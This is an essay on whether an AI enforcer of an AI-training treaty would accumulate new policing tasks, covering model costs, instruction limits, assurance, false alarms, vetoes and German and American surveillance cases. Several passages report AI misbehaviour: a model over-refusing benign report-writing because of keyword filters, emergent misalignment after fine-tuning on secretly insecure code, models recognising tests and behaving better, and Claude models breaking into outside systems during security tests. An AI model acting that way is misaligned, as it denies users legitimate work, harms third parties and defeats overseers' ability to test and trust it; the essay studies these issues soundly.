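AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long jobs, can do substantial work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Programs are a favourable case because anyone can run the copy and compare it with the original, whereas police work rarely has such a clear test.

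Running a model is also cheap. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 blog post from a company that sells AI monitoring tools, describes an experiment in which models wrote business reports to order. The 2,345 calls cost $209 in total. The average call cost about 2 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9 cents with Claude Opus 4.7, 20 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 cents with GPT-5.5. Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, which would pay for about 120 calls to GPT-5.5 or 2,300 to DeepSeek.

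Computation can still become expensive when an enforcer watches a large part of the economy. If the hacking task required a billion checks a day at 2 cents each, it would cost $20 million a day, or more than $7 billion a year. A simple filter that passed only 2% of cases to the model would cut this to $400,000 a day, plus the cost of the filter. A group of governments could easily afford that, though it would still be a substantial expense.

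### Rules that accumulate

If operators add tasks by adding instructions, an AI enforcer may eventually have too many to follow. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues tested this with a new benchmark, IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 particular words. When all 500 were required, even the best models included only 68% of them.

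That result is out of date. When Arize repeated the test, newer models included all 500 words, so the company had to make the list much longer. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro started missing words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of them at 5,000.

Stricter tests give much worse results. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on a short text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. A program checked whether the text met all of them. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time when there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules,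 no model produced a single answer that followed every rule.

The tests differ partly because including a word is easy, while counting paragraphs requires attention throughout the text. They also measure success differently. IFScale gives credit for each instruction followed, whereas Vasileva and Eliav also count how often a model follows all of them. A model that follows each of 100 instructions 99% of the time, with independent errors, will follow all 100 only 37% of the time. To follow the whole set 99% of the time, it would have to follow each one 99.99% of the time.

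The stricter measure is often the relevant one for an enforcer, because a police officer who follows 99 of the 100 rules for a search may still have searched illegally. Vasileva found that asking models to plan first did not help, and that letting them correct themselves or try five times raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

But an enforcer doesn't have to read all its rules at once. The benchmark *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions for real AI agents, which average about 1,700 words and 12 constraints, and suggests splitting long ones among several smaller tasks. One copy of the treaty enforcer could read only the tax rules and another only the rules on hacking. Rules common to every task, such as how to treat diplomats or which request takes priority, would still accumulate, but most others would not.

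The number of instructions is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect the tenth task to cost more than the second, and a better reason to doubt that a model would carry out any one complicated task exactly as its principals wanted. Both problems may shrink quickly, since the limit on IFScale rose about tenfold in a year and the models in these tests are no longer the newest.

### Effects on existing tasks

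A single extra requirement can make a model worse at something else. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to format its answers in a particular way while solving arithmetic problems. Its arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% to 27%.

Safety features can also conflict with new tasks. Arize found that Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the reports, apparently because a filter reacted to words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". An enforcer looking for biological weapons would routinely read about anthrax. Its developers could turn the filter off, but they would then have to show that this was safe for all the enforcer's other tasks.

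If instructions are not enough and developers train the model for a new task, the training can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers intended. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

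Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is broad but uneven, so a few test questions could easily miss it. They tried different training schedules but found no strong cases in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which answers would become worse, so developers might eventually use it to find some of the damage cheaply.

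Most enforcement tasks are unlike secretly writing bad code, and training a model to read electricity meters would probably do little harm. The hacking task is more worrying. Police might want the enforcer to pose as a buyer of stolen data or break into criminals' servers, which would mean training it to deceive people and attack computers.

If each round of training could affect every existing task, developers would have to retest them all whenever they added one. Adding the twentieth task would require twenty tests, and adding all twenty one at a time would require 210. Automation could keep testing costs low, but each new task would still cost more to add than the last. Developers could avoid this increase by training a separate copy of the model for each task, but they would then have more models to maintain.

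### Assurance for a model already in use

Repeating a good test is easy, but no good test exists for some of the most important questions about an enforcer, as a dispute about one company's current models shows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its Claude models as "low". The argument depended on eight main claims, including that the models probably did not have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations would be very unlikely to have escaped notice. One limitation Anthropic listed was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

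METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a longer investigation might have raised or lowered their concern.

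People could not rely much on an AI enforcer's abilities being limited, because its principals would want it to be more capable than anyone it might have to stop.

More access does not necessarily settle such questions. Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered whether AI might speed up research dangerously. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

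Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each has gaps.

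Safeguards for familiar dangers can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic had every reason to watch closely for uses of its models related to chemical and biological weapons. But according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for such uses.

Some of this assurance would serve several tasks. If researchers could prove that a model would never turn against its principals in any situation, nobody would have to prove it again for tax work. But the *Risk Report* describes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and a new task is a new context, so the principals would still have to look for new problems.

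### 100,000 false alarms a day

Suppose the hacking task requires a billion checks a day and the enforcer raises a false alarm in 0.01% of them. Even that low rate produces 100,000 false alarms a day. If a person needs ten minutes to look into each, the work takes about 16,700 hours a day, or some 2,080 people working eight-hour days. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $300 million a year.

The job would also be very dull. If there were ten real attacks a day, a reviewer who handled 48 alarms a day would see one about every 208 working days. Many reviewers would probably start approving or dismissing alarms without really looking.

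A second AI could examine the alarms first, which would cost 41 cents each, or $41,000 a day. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, people would have to review the remaining 1,000, which would take about 167 hours. They should also recheck 1% of the dismissed alarms, which would take another 165 hours. The whole job would need about 42 people instead of 2,080.

This calculation assumes that the second AI usually corrects the first one's errors. If the two had similar weaknesses and the second repeated half of those errors, 50,000 false alarms would remain and the work would take more than 1,000 people. Two copies of the same model looking at the same evidence might well have this problem.

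A small sample is also likely to miss rare mistakes. If the second AI wrongly dismissed one real attack a day, a 1% sample would include one about every 100 days. That detection rate may be acceptable for tax errors but probably isn't for biological weapons.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI review on a similar scale, a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. An initial AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

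At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to do Claude's part of the work, or more than 750 years for one person working full time. AI review therefore made a far more thorough search possible. But Claude was reviewing Claude, so the reviewer could have shared some blind spots with the model it reviewed. The search also found the known incidents again, but that doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed.

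AI review also cannot undo the harm a mistake has already caused. If the enforcer cuts off a data centre as soon as it detects an attack, a review ten minutes later may restore the power but not the customers' lost work. Making the enforcer wait for the review would avoid this, but real attacks might continue in the meantime.

Each task would produce its own alarms, so the reviewers of hacking alarms could not take on biological weapons without neglecting hacking. Although the two tasks could share sensors, the enforcer would have to add about as many reviewers as a separate body would need for the same work.

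### Which costs principals would see

Computation, drafting rules and the first round of review will probably become cheaper. So will assurance, where a reliable measure of success exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, chosen partly because public benchmarks could measure success. The best AI methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and co-authors warn that automating research is riskier when human judges might not notice its errors.

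Enforcing the computing tax is closer to the measurable kind of task, because an auditor can work out the correct bill. Policing biological weapons is closer to the kind that is hard to measure, since nobody may know that the enforcer missed a weapon until people fall ill. Even if the AI itself were free, laboratory sensors would still be expensive, agreement among states would still be hard to reach, and harm to innocent people would still matter. The first half of premise 3 holds for smuggled chips and nearly holds for the tax, but it fails for hacking and biological weapons.

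Principals, however, respond to the costs they expect. They would notice the price of laboratory sensors, which somebody has to buy before the work can start, but they could easily overlook assurance, because the enforcer can start without it. Interference would appear later and in other tasks, where people might attribute it to something else. Mistakes would mostly hurt people who had no part in the decision to add the task.

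Principals may also misjudge how well the AI would do the work. Lopopolo argues in *Aligned to whom?* (2026) that people can't properly judge AI in fields they don't know well. As a software engineer, he sees flaws in the code that models write, which makes him reluctant to trust them with accounting or law. Someone without that experience might notice only that the answers are fluent. A finance minister could probably spot a bad tax assessment, but would have to rely on others to judge the enforcer's work in virology.

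The hacking task could therefore look almost free when the police ask for it, even though its full cost is high. Human review is the remaining cost most likely to change that, if the principals insist on it from the start. If they required a person to examine every alarm, the request would include 2,080 salaries, and someone reviewing the budget would again question why arms inspectors were pursuing hackers.

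## Whether new tasks would go to the same enforcer or to a separate one

According to the second half of premise 3, an existing AI enforcer can do an adjacent task for far less than a separate body would cost. The 2,080 people who check hacking alarms would cost as much in a new agency as in the treaty enforcer, so their salaries give the principals no reason to prefer either.

The obvious objection is that if a government can give its enforcer a new job by writing a page of instructions, it can just as easily start a second copy of the model and give the instructions to that. The result would be many enforcers with short mandates, as in the worked example with shareable assets, where the existing AI got no new tasks.

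### New bodies that cost little to create

Something similar has already happened among states. The theory that states use, select or change existing institutions before creating new ones depends on creation being difficult. In *Low-Cost Institutions*, Abbott and Faude (2020) describe bodies that are fairly easy to create. These have simple procedures and rest on non-binding understandings instead of treaties. Ministers, regulators or private groups take part directly, sometimes in place of states. Such bodies are usually much cheaper to set up, run, alter and leave than treaty organisations, and members give up less sovereignty.

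Over about thirty years, the number of informal organisations of governments rose from 27 to 72, networks of officials from 25 to 141, and international public-private partnerships from 26 to 167. States also deposited fewer multilateral treaties with the United Nations, from about 35 in each decade between 1950 and 2000 to 20 in the next decade and none between 2011 and 2013. Low cost may not explain all of this, because deadlock in the older organisations would also have pushed states to look elsewhere.

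In several of these cases a capable body already existed. When states wanted to combat money laundering in 1989, they could have turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the OECD, but they set up the Financial Action Task Force. Creating a new body didn't stop the IMF from later taking on measures against money laundering too, so the case is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks.

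States have reasons besides cost to create a new body. Major changes to an existing organisation usually require unanimity, so one member can block them, whereas the founders of an informal body can leave objectors out. The officials who will sit on the new body also gain influence, so they have an incentive to promote it. If a few members of the AI treaty refused to let its enforcer police hacking, the others might build their own system to police it.

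Principals may also create a new body because they have lost confidence in the old one. *Bad versus good enough* (2025), an article in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, examines why decision-makers create institutions when an existing one appears good enough. Earlier research had stressed their bias toward the status quo. The article's subtitle points to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad experiences more weight than good ones. An AI enforcer might uphold the training ban for ten years without trouble and then cut off a hospital's power by mistake. When ministers next had a task to assign, they might think mainly of the hospital. If the enforcer had a clean record, status quo bias would favor giving it the task.

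Abbott and Faude's argument has an important limit for enforcers, because low-cost institutions cannot adopt binding rules or carry out strong monitoring and enforcement. Abbott and Faude think treaty bodies work better where states have strong reasons to cheat and cheating is hard to detect. Both conditions fit a ban on training powerful AI fairly well. In 2003 a group of states created the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative was low-cost partly because the states avoided amending the law of the sea, but this left them without authority to stop such shipments on the high seas, a power that an enforcer would want.

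AI could make monitoring much cheaper, but it would not make states any more willing to let someone coerce them. The rise of low-cost institutions is therefore decent evidence that principals would create separate bodies to watch, report and advise, but much weaker evidence that they would create separate bodies that can switch things off.

Cheap bodies also do not necessarily stay small. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) document that many informal networks have since admitted dissenting countries, set up or expanded independent secretariats, and obtained legal immunities for their staff and assets. Some have discussed becoming full international organisations. A government that creates ten small enforcers to avoid having one that keeps growing may therefore find that several of them grow.

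### Dividing the work

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* outlines several ways to divide the job of keeping the peace. In one version, separate systems handle biological threats, unsafe AI, negotiation between countries, and so on. In a second, a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies, and an American system oversees everyone else. In a third, modelled on the American constitution, one system decides what to do, another verifies that the action is within the mandate, and another carries it out.

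Only the division by subject would keep each mandate short. If the principals wanted to police hacking, they could add a hacking system and leave the others unchanged. Under the constitutional version, the hacking task would pass through all three systems, and all three mandates would grow. The verifying system could block an action that went beyond its mandate, but it would have no grounds to object once the principals had added hacking to that mandate. The two national watchmen would probably both get the task. They might obstruct each other, and the author leaves open what would happen if the American system tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to prevent an intervention.

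In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a general argument for dividing AI by subject. He proposes that very advanced AI could consist of many bounded services, including a service that develops new services, instead of one general agent. A translation service might draw on a lot of chemistry and history, but only to translate text. Drexler sees little benefit in merging the daily work of, say, organic chemistry and financial management, because each uses so little knowledge from the other field.

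He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. If a new task lands in a gap rather than on an existing tile, developers can adapt a nearby service or have a development service build a new one, which takes longer and costs more the first time. In the treaty example, the development service would produce a laboratory inspector, perhaps reusing parts that developers had already tested, so nobody would need to send the data-centre inspector into laboratories.

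When Drexler was writing, developers used separate networks for recognising faces, classifying images and translating French. Language models have since combined many skills in one system, which weakens the technical case for separate services. But a general model can still be run as many separate services, each with its own instructions, data and permissions.

The bigger difficulty is that Drexler's account of how software could be organised does not settle who controls it. One agency could own a thousand bounded services, and the people it policed would have good reason to regard it as one enforcer. His fully developed version includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them to users as a seamless whole.

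### What a second enforcer could copy, share or have to build

An existing enforcer has a cost advantage only if the new task needs something that a separate enforcer would struggle to obtain. Some shared assets are much harder to obtain than others.

Training a powerful model is expensive, but copying it afterwards costs almost nothing. Drexler points out that when many systems use the results of centralised learning, each one's share of the cost falls in proportion to their number. This saving is the same whether the systems belong to one agency or to twenty. Teece thinks firms struggle to sell unwritten know-how, but this is less of an obstacle with an AI model, because its owner can copy much of its know-how.

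The principals may still refuse to copy the enforcer's model. Each copy gives thieves another target. The night watchman would also have a duty to prevent any comparably powerful AI that was not aligned to it, so a second enforcer of similar strength would need its approval. The principals could avoid making copies by letting other bodies send requests to a single central model, but whoever ran that model would have some power over all those bodies.

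**Computing power.** A new task needs extra computation whichever enforcer does it, because two bodies cannot use the same chip at the same moment. This cost therefore hardly affects the choice. An enforcer with idle machines is an exception, since Teece thinks excess capacity also leads firms to diversify. But idle computing power is easy to rent out, so the enforcer could make use of it without taking on the task itself.

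**Sensors and data access.** Meters in every data centre are expensive to install, and a second set would be wasteful. The first enforcer can send its readings to a separate body at little expense, and it can send less than it collects, such as monthly totals instead of a live feed. But if the readings were used to set a tax, operators would be just as tempted to tamper with the meters when a separate body collected it.

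If a new task requires force, a second body could install its own switches for cutting off data centres, but that would be expensive, and two enforcers with rival switches could easily work against each other. The second body could instead ask the first enforcer to act. This goes much further than asking for meter readings, because it expands the first enforcer's mandate even though the two bodies are separate. For example, if the tax office has the treaty enforcer shut down a company that hasn't paid its taxes, the treaty enforcer is now enforcing tax law.

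The existing enforcer has a legal advantage over a new one when the wording of its treaty already covers the new task. A treaty that allowed it to stop "dangerous computing" could be stretched to cover hacking without a vote, while a new agency would start with no authority. Letting the AI settle disputes about its own duties, as the night-watchman proposal suggests, could make the stretching even easier. If the new task requires an amendment to the treaty, principals have to negotiate anyway, and negotiation is also the main difficulty in writing the same powers into a second law or treaty.

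Some of the principals' trust in the first enforcer would carry over to a second one. If China were satisfied that the first enforcer's model contained no hidden backdoor, it could compare the files to confirm that the second was running the same model. It would still have to find out who could give the second enforcer orders, who guarded its machines and who could change its instructions. Those checks might take years, especially between rivals.

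General tests already done on the existing enforcer's model remain useful for a separate enforcer that runs an identical copy, and either enforcer would need new tests for the new task. If developers retrain the model for each task, a single system has to be retested on all its earlier tasks each time. Adding 20 tasks one by one would then take 210 tests for a single system, compared with 20 for separate systems.

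However, that comparison assumes that the separate systems don't interact. Drexler warns that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and thinks the conditions for avoiding this need more study. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so testing each system once and each pair once also takes 210 tests. Most pairs would probably never interact, but a shared coordinating system would make it harder to be sure of that.

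### Bodies that are separate only on paper

Adding a separate enforcer is cheap only if it shares resources with existing ones, and enforcers that share a model and a data feed can fail together. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of attack, every enforcer using it will miss that attack. If someone tampers with a meter, every enforcer that relies on it gets the wrong number.

Drexler discusses an argument that several general AI agents with the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions would in effect be one agent, and so would be useless as checks on each other. His answer is to use diverse systems, which he considers essential for independent checks. But an independent second enforcer might need a model from another developer and some sensors of its own, which would raise the price of a separate body in the worked example from 3 back toward 51. Principals who insisted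 on independence could therefore find that using the existing enforcer was again the cheap option.

Low-cost separation still has considerable advantages. A tax system with no link to the switches cannot cut off a data centre just because its model makes a bad decision. It would first have to break into the enforcer's controls, which is a realistic worry because Claude models have broken into real outside systems during security tests. Separation also limits people, since a finance minister who controls the tax system does not automatically control the switches. These benefits depend mostly on who can give each body orders and what each can do, and little on whether both use the same model.

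Such a separation is easy to undo. If the same states control both bodies, they can end it whenever they want. Abbott and Faude list flexibility as a strength of low-cost institutions, citing the Financial Stability Forum, which the G20 countries quickly restructured into the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis. Two AI systems running the same model would be easier to combine than two groups of officials, because somebody would only have to give the tax system permission to use the switches.

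### When one enforcer would keep growing

For each new task, the saving from using the existing enforcer is roughly

D + L − I

where D is the cost of duplicating whatever the second body can neither copy nor share, L is the cost of running the links between the two bodies, and I is the interference that separation would avoid. The existing enforcer gets the task if this saving is larger than r, the principals' dislike of concentrated power expressed as a cost.

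The computing tax needs data but not force. A tax office could receive monthly totals, send out bills and use the ordinary courts against anyone who refused to pay. The office would have nothing to duplicate, so D is close to zero. If L is 2 and I is 1, the saving is only 1, and principals with an r of 5 would create the tax office.

Hacking is a different matter because an attack can do its damage in minutes. A separate hacking agency would need its own switches or a very fast way to get the treaty enforcer to use them. If D is 30, L is 5 and I is 10, the saving is 25, and the same principals would give the task to the existing enforcer. (These numbers are invented, but I would have to be very large to reverse the result.)

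The existing enforcer would have only a modest advantage in searching for biological weapons, although this is the most alarming of the four requests. Neither body has the laboratory sensors, so the principals would have to buy them either way. The existing enforcer could easily pass on reports of suspicious computing, and health inspectors or police could close a laboratory. It would have a large advantage only if it had to stop the computing itself at once. For smuggled chips, a second body could work from a copy of the register, but it would largely repeat what the existing enforcer already does.

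Economies of scope therefore favour expanding one enforcer mainly when the new task needs quick coercion through equipment the enforcer already controls. They also favour it when the enforcer's mandate is vague enough to cover the task, when the principals will not allow another system of similar power, or when the principals want any second body to be truly independent. They give the existing enforcer little advantage when a task needs only a copy of the model and a data feed.

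This is awkward for premise 3, which holds only if both of its halves are true of the same task. The tax would cost almost nothing to add, but so would a separate tax office. Hacking is much cheaper to police with the existing switches, but policing it properly is expensive. Smuggled chips come closest to satisfying both halves, but policing them was hardly a new task.

But principals might not make the comparison this carefully. The proposal for a separate hacking agency would have to list its reviewers, legal staff and compensation fund, while the existing enforcer could start work without such a list. The separate agency could then look more expensive only because someone had written down its costs.

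## Restraints on new tasks that do not depend on cost

Principals who underestimate a task's cost might still turn it down for other reasons, or be unable to assign it alone. A treaty could give every major power a veto over new tasks, a law could reserve the enforcer's data for one purpose, and developers could train the enforcer to decline work outside its mandate. Premise 4 of the argument for creep is that no such restraint would take the place of cost, but all three could work even if the task were free.

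### A veto for every power

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, changing the AI's duties requires a consensus of the world's major powers, and the author wants such changes to be difficult. Suppose there are five powers and each accepts a proposed task with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All five then accept it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If each accepts with probability 0.9, the task passes 59% of the time.

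The number of powers also matters, and might change. The author does not want the amendment rule to name the United States or China, because they may no longer be important in a hundred years.

| Chance that each power accepts | 3 powers | 5 powers | 10 powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

These figures probably overstate the veto's strength, because governments' opinions are not independent. If the five powers always agreed with one another, a task that each accepts 70% of the time would pass 70% of the time. They would agree most after a shared scare, like the one that led the security ministries to ask the treaty enforcer to look for biological weapons, so the veto would be weakest when the pressure for new tasks was greatest.

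Supporters of a task can also propose it again. If each attempt has a 17% chance of success, the task has an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The true figure is lower because a power with a settled objection would keep refusing. Once the task is in the mandate, removing it requires the same consensus, so a single satisfied power can keep it going indefinitely. The UN Security Council did, however, vote unanimously to narrow its Colombia mission.

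Principals who cannot get the mandate amended could argue that it already covers what they want. One option in the proposal is to settle such disputes by telling the AI to do whatever a fair bargain among the powers would produce, with each power's influence proportional to its strength. A weak power could not then veto an interpretation. If the powers disagreed about whether preventing bioterrorism includes inspecting every vaccine laboratory, a country with a twentieth of the world's power would have about a twentieth of the influence.

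### Trading one task for another

Powers with vetoes can also bargain. Suppose each of the five wants one new task. The task is worth 10 to the power that wants it, and each of the other four loses 1, perhaps because of the extra inspections. If they vote on the tasks one by one, four powers veto each task and none passes. If they vote on all five together, each power gains 10 from its own task and loses 4 from the others, so the package passes and the enforcer gets five more tasks.

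Whether the trade works depends on what the tasks cost to run. If each costs *c* and the powers share the bill equally, each power pays a fifth of the cost of five tasks, which is *c*. Its net gain is then

10 − 4 − c

so the package passes only if *c* is below 6. With a human inspectorate that costs 8 per task, each power would lose 2 and the trade would fail. With an AI that costs 1 per task, each power gains 5. The veto is therefore less independent of cost than it seems, because cheap tasks are easier to trade.

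No power expects to lose from the package, since each could have vetoed it. But smaller states and the people subject to inspection have no vote. If each task also did them 8 units of harm, it would do more harm than good overall (10 − 4 − 1 − 8 = −3), and the package would still pass.

The night-watchman proposal predicts this kind of bargaining when the powers first write the mandate. It compares this with the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states compromised over the slave trade and over how many representatives each would have, because they all wanted a union. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, since the enslaved people harmed by the first compromise had no part in making it. The proposal also predicts that AI will help find compromises. Nothing would stop the powers from using the same help later, and an AI might need only an afternoon to find a five-way exchange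 of favours that would take diplomats months.

A dislike of concentrated power could still lead the powers to reject the trade. If each power counted 1.5 against every added task for making the enforcer more powerful, the package of five would be worth 7.5 less to it, turning its gain of 5 into a loss of 2.5. Rivals such as the United States and China might well feel this dislike strongly, at least at first.

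### German toll data

Purpose limitation is a legal rule that data collected or powers granted for one purpose may not be used for another. Germany has had such a rule for its motorway toll on lorries since before the toll began on 1 January 2005. Units in the lorries record their routes by satellite positioning, and the operator, Toll Collect, calculates the charges from these records. The data include each lorry's number plate, where it drove and when, so they would clearly be useful to the police.

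*Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes how the first version of the rule failed almost immediately. The original toll act allowed the data to be used only for the toll. In August 2003, however, a local court in Gummersbach read this restriction narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure and ordered the seizure of data about a stolen container lorry. The federal data protection commissioner then asked for clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that ruled out any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other laws.

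The requests began within a year of the toll's introduction. In November 2005 two lorries ran over and killed an attendant at a truck stop, and the police could not identify the drivers. Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble called for police access to the toll data. The police union GdP supported access in *Freiberg* (2005), but only for very serious crimes such as terrorism, not for minor offences. In July 2006 an 18-year-old woman was found murdered beside a motorway car park, and the union repeated the request (GdP, 2006).

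By October the government wanted to open the data to prosecutors, and perhaps also to police trying to prevent harm, according to Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006), an official answer to questions from members of parliament. The government cited the two killings as its reasons. But publishing a composite picture of the suspect had already led police to arrest a lorry driver for the 2006 murder, less than eight weeks after the body was found.

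The ban survived this too. Another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, was still complaining about it in 2013, according to The Local's *Friedrich*. He raised it in coalition talks, and the FDP, the liberal party, attacked him for this in *Union sehnt sich nach Schnüffelstaat* (2013). A year later the head of the federal criminal police asked for access to the data in exceptional cases of the most serious crime. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, the transport minister, who was planning a car toll, replied that the security agencies would get toll data "under no circumstances". In 2017 the FDP rejected another proposal as a broken promise.

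Parliament made one exception, for a task much more closely related to the toll. European rules limit cabotage, which here means domestic freight carried inside Germany by a foreign haulier. The federal office that polices the toll also enforces these limits, and parliament let it use toll data when it already suspected a violation. That permission was due to end on 31 December 2025.

German hauliers, who compete with the foreign ones, wanted more, and BGL's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) asked for unlimited checks without any suspicion. About 800,000 lorries use German roads each day, and the association argued that the state could not realistically hire enough inspectors, so it should use the data it already had. This is almost purely an argument from low incremental cost, made by an interest group that stood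 to gain.

Parliament amended the toll act on 1 December 2025 but did not give the hauliers what they wanted. The *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) changes neither the purpose limitation nor the end date for cabotage checks, so the exception should have lapsed that month unless a separate law extended it. The limit on police use has held for more than twenty years despite opposition from interior ministers in several governments.

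### American number-plate readers

Flock Safety sells American police departments cameras that photograph the number plates of passing cars. The system instantly compares each plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles that police are looking for (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Departments can also search one another's records. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes the result as a nationwide surveillance system that needs no warrant.

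In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that local officers were running national searches on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Stanley notes that ICE was already using a similar system run by Motorola in 2019. More than 2,300 police departments now assist ICE, and *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that this can include sharing Flock data. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars may therefore be helping with deportations.

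A post collected in *flock*, by Cushing, Masnick and Maass on the sharply critical technology blog Techdirt, mentions other uses, such as officers tracking their ex-wives and searches for women seeking abortions. An officer who tracks an ex-wife is abusing the system for private reasons, which is not demand-driven creep. Immigration searches are a better example, because a government agency wanted them and other agencies agreed to help.

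Local limits have had trouble reaching outside agencies. Bluffton, a town in South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that flags unusual searches, and a public website about its cameras. But according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a campaign against the cameras, none of these measures covers the outside agencies that search the town's data.

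Officials may also misunderstand what they are limiting. In April 2026 a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked Flock whether its system could map where a particular vehicle had been. The company's security chief replied that it did not create "a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". In *Flock Lied About its ALPR technology. What Else Has It Lied About?*, Marlow and Stanley (2026) cite this exchange first in arguing that the company has repeatedly lied to local officials.

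Some cities have resorted to covering their license plate cameras with rubbish bags. DeFlock The USA's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 House Democrats demanded answers from ICE about its use of data from such cameras.

### Why one limit held and the other did not

The most plausible explanation is the number of people who can each approve a request. In Germany, one operator holds the toll data under one national law, so the police need a majority in parliament. In the American network, ICE needs only one officer with access who is willing to run the search. If each of 4,000 agencies has an independent 0.1% chance of agreeing to a request, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Even very strong reluctance therefore stops almost no tasks when any one agency can agree. This is the reverse of the veto arithmetic,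 in which everyone must agree and moderate reluctance is enough to stop most tasks.

The wording of the German rule probably helped too. Because a judge had got around the first version, parliament specifically ruled out seizure under other laws. An American town's audit policy does not bind a sheriff in another state.

The two systems also began with different purposes. The German data belonged to a transport agency, so using them to catch murderers would have been an obvious change of purpose. The American cameras were police equipment from early on, and finding a car for immigration officers looks much like finding one for detectives. German politicians could also point to a promise that the data would stay within the toll system. *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a statement by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, maintains that parliament approved the system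 only on that condition.

German constitutional law recognises a right to control one's own personal data, which gave opponents another argument. But the Wissenschaftliche Dienste thought the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, because the state also has a duty to prosecute. The toll records cover only lorries, so German police had less to gain from access than ICE has from cameras that photograph ordinary cars.

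Two cases are not enough to tell all these explanations apart, especially two that attract attention because they turned out so differently. The Dutch motorway cameras add a little more evidence, since the Netherlands is also a European country with strong data protection. The restraint there was a minister's assurance to parliament, and it lasted less than four years.

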